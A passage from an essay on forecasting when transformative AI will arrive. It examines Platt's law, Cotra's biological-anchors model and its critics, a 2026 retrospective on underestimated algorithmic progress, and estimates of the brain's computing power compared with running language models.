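He also invoked Platt's law, a half-serious rule named after the writer Charles Platt, by which every forecast puts strong AI thirty years in the future. Cotra's 2052 was 32 years away when she published. The dates that people in this debate have given fit the rule only roughly:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 for a supercomputer, 2030 for a $1,000 computer | 22 to 42 |
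| Vinge | 1993 | 2023 | 30 |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 for a $1,000 computer | 22 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | 24 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 32 |
| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | 2029 | 5 |

The one exact match is weak evidence, because Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, mentioned Platt's law in the same speech and may have chosen thirty years as a joke. He also gave a more careful range, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The dates that Moravec gave in 1988 and Kurzweil gave in 2001 are for hardware.

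Matthew Barnett, another commenter, tested the law on a larger collection of forecasts from AI Impacts. His fitted line did not match the law well. The fit improved when he dropped every forecast later than 2100, a cut he called arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead. Alexander thought that expected dates had probably become about a year later with each passing year since 1960, but saw no clear sign of this after 1980. Open Philanthropy's own reports didn't all give a date thirty years away either. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that one gave a much later date than Cotra's and another a much earlier one.

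The forecasters in the table did not keep postponing their own dates. Kurzweil kept the same date for nearly twenty years, so it is now close, and Cotra revised hers to be twelve years sooner. The dates get later only from one forecaster to another, from Moravec's 2010 to Kurzweil's 2023 to Cotra's 2052.

Rising brain figures don't explain even that pattern. Cotra's forecast, made in 2020, gave a date 29 years later than Kurzweil's from 2001, but her brain figure was lower than his 2 × 10^16, at 10^15, or 10^16 with her allowance for inefficient engineering. Kurzweil's figure was about two thousand times Moravec's from 1988, yet his date for the same kind of machine, a $1,000 computer, was seven years earlier because he expected prices to fall faster.

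### An upper limit instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, thought Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Cotra's model. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that it had most of the specific weaknesses he had heard people name, but still found it useful. The model estimates when one very expensive route to AI becomes affordable. Somebody may find a cheaper route first, so the date is a soft upper limit.

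In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky quoted Cotra to show that she had considered routes other than modern machine learning. She still treated 2052 as a rough central estimate because other obstacles, such as a shortage of suitable data, could cause delays. Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020. He argued that if transformative AI arrived around 2060, as he expected, the forecast looked impressive beside the common view that such AI was nowhere near.

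On the comparison with watts, he said he would also take energy seriously if AI improved steadily with the power it used and showed insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computation did show such patterns.

An upper limit on AI's arrival date still holds if the brain figure behind it is too high, though the limit is later than it needs to be. It may fail if the figure is too low, so someone who wants a safe limit has a good reason to choose a high figure, as Sandberg did in 2009. The limit becomes misleading if a reader mistakes it for the expected date.

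Yudkowsky answered this too. The limit holds only if a brain-sized network trained by known methods would reach human intelligence, and he thought it probably would not. He suspected that the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up, would level off not far beyond GPT-3's abilities. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design was a strong contender.

In 2022, Alexander leaned towards Karnofsky's view, without much enthusiasm. He was nervous that Cotra's requirements ranged over seventeen orders of magnitude while four of her six estimates gave dates within twenty years of 2050. When he changed several of her assumptions at once, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is weaker evidence that the forecast is robust than it looks, because he assumed faster algorithmic progress but slower growth in computing and spending, and these changes partly cancel.

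### A forecast that needs a high brain figure

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and by the transformative kind they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the chances of ten steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones succeed:

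| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

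Multiplied together, the chances come to 0.4 percent. The lowest, 16 percent, depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. They gave an 80 percent chance that AI will need computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction. They estimated that the hardware of the time was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude in 15 years.

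A lower estimate of the brain's computing power nearly closes the gap between the cost of an hour of computing and the $25 target. At Cotra's 2020 price of a dollar for 10^17 operations, an hour at 10^15 FLOP/s costs $36. An hour costs $3.6 million at 10^20 FLOP/s and $36 million at 10^21.

Even so, a lower figure would not overturn their conclusion. If the running cost were certain to fall below $25 an hour, the product of their ten probabilities would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. If chip production were also certain to be sufficient, it would reach about 5 percent. It would stay low because of other steps, such as learning speed, robots, regulation and war. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result, but argued that they had properly accounted for how the steps depend on one another.

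Their brain figure was about a hundred to a thousand times the speed of the fastest computer in 2023, so it fits the suspicion of upward drift better than most recent figures do. Including it raises the median for figures published since 2015 from 3 × 10^15 to 10^16, which is still a hundredth of the median for 2002 to 2012. Neither author was defending a general doubt about AI. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both expected AGI eventually.

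### What went wrong with 2052

Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026, when most of the dates under discussion ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He concluded that she had been largely right about the importance of computing and the growth in spending, and that her main error was underestimating the rate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they had become about three times as efficient each year.

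Cotra had said she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI because that goal is broader and less well defined. Later research showed that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier was an easy one. Christiano had found the same problem with chess.

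Alexander compared the forecasts with what happened using a 2025 report card by John Crox, which drew on Epoch AI's measurements to assess a later model. Tom Davidson had built that model for Open Philanthropy to estimate how quickly AI would go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Alexander reports that effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with 3.6 in the forecasts, and that Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043 with the measured rates.

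The 3.6 needs some care. Alexander uses the same number for the measured growth in physical computing, which combines with threefold algorithmic progress to give 10.7. Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 come to about 2.5. A simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. GPT-3 took 10^23 operations to train, and Cotra's middle requirement was 10^33, a gap of ten orders of magnitude:

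| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 25 | 2045 |
| 3.6 times | 18 | 2038 |
| 10.7 times | 10 | 2030 |

An error in the growth rate compounds every year, unlike an error in the brain figure. Over ten years, the difference between annual growth factors of 3.6 and 10.7 compounds to a factor of about 50,000, which is larger than a thousandfold error in the brain figure.

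However, faster growth may not explain the whole change in Davidson's model. Using measured growth rates alone may move the date for full automation only to about 2034. Getting to 2030 or earlier can also require cutting the training requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, based on how much research work AI could already do in 2024. This cut is the opposite of moving the goalposts, because the requirement fell as AI improved.

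The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. This higher range measures how quickly developers learn to reach an existing level of ability with less computing, so it may not apply to a level that no model has reached.

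Critics of the retrospective thought it was too lenient toward Cotra. They pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as the kind of new approach Yudkowsky had warned about. GPT-5 used perhaps at most ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before, but progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when these models appeared.

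Alexander thought the change was real but too small to matter much across so many orders of magnitude. The dates support him on the main error, which was Cotra's low rate of algorithmic progress. The usual estimate of threefold progress comes from data for 2012 to 2023, mostly before reasoning models, so Cotra's rate was too low even without them. Reasoning models may still explain some of the later acceleration.

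Another complaint is that if Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable-sounding date. She had room to do so, since her 2022 revision to 2040 came mainly from other changes. Alexander became less suspicious after looking into this, because Cotra had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, and even its unadjusted rate was too slow. Nobody can tell from the published numbers whether she would have made such an adjustment, or why Moravec changed his figure in 1998.

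The retrospective also compares Cotra's forecast with newer forecasts, because the event had not yet happened. If progress slows sharply, 2052 could still be closer to the actual date than 2030.

### What the leading models reveal about the brain figure

Forecasters can now compare brain figures with working AI systems, although the makers of the strongest models seldom publish their sizes. Running a language model takes about two operations for each active parameter to produce one token, a word or part of a word. At 100 tokens a second, that gives:

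| Active parameters | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| 10^11 (about the size of GPT-3) | 2 × 10^13 |
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 5 × 10^12 | 10^15 |

By this rule, a model would need about five trillion active parameters to match Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s while writing a single answer. A system uses proportionally more computing power if it writes many answers at once and picks the best.

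One can rule out the highest figures for these models even without knowing their sizes. If one copy of a model ran at 10^20 operations per second, a cluster as large as xAI's Colossus could serve only one user at a time. Companies serve huge numbers of users at once, so each copy must run far below 10^20, and even further below Dettmers's figure of 10^21.

In early 2026, Alexander described these models as moving through tasks that take people hours and about to reach those that take a day. By the end of the year, models running at such speeds often completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Work of this kind clearly does not require 10^20 operations per second, which counts against forecasts that treat a figure that high as a minimum for AI in general.

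The brain could still perform 10^20 operations per second or more. It also controls a body, interprets a constant stream of sight and sound, and keeps learning throughout life, while a language model does most of its learning in training. Even if a model could do everything a person does with 10^14 operations per second, the brain might use far more computation than those tasks require. In that case, the estimate of the computation needed to match a person would fall, but the estimate for simulating the brain would stay the same.

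Failures are just as hard to interpret. A model running at 10^15 may fail at something people find easy because it had the wrong training data or too little practice, or because it needs a better algorithm. To attribute the failure to an underestimate of the brain's computing power, someone would have to show that the same system succeeds with more computing power and no other changes.
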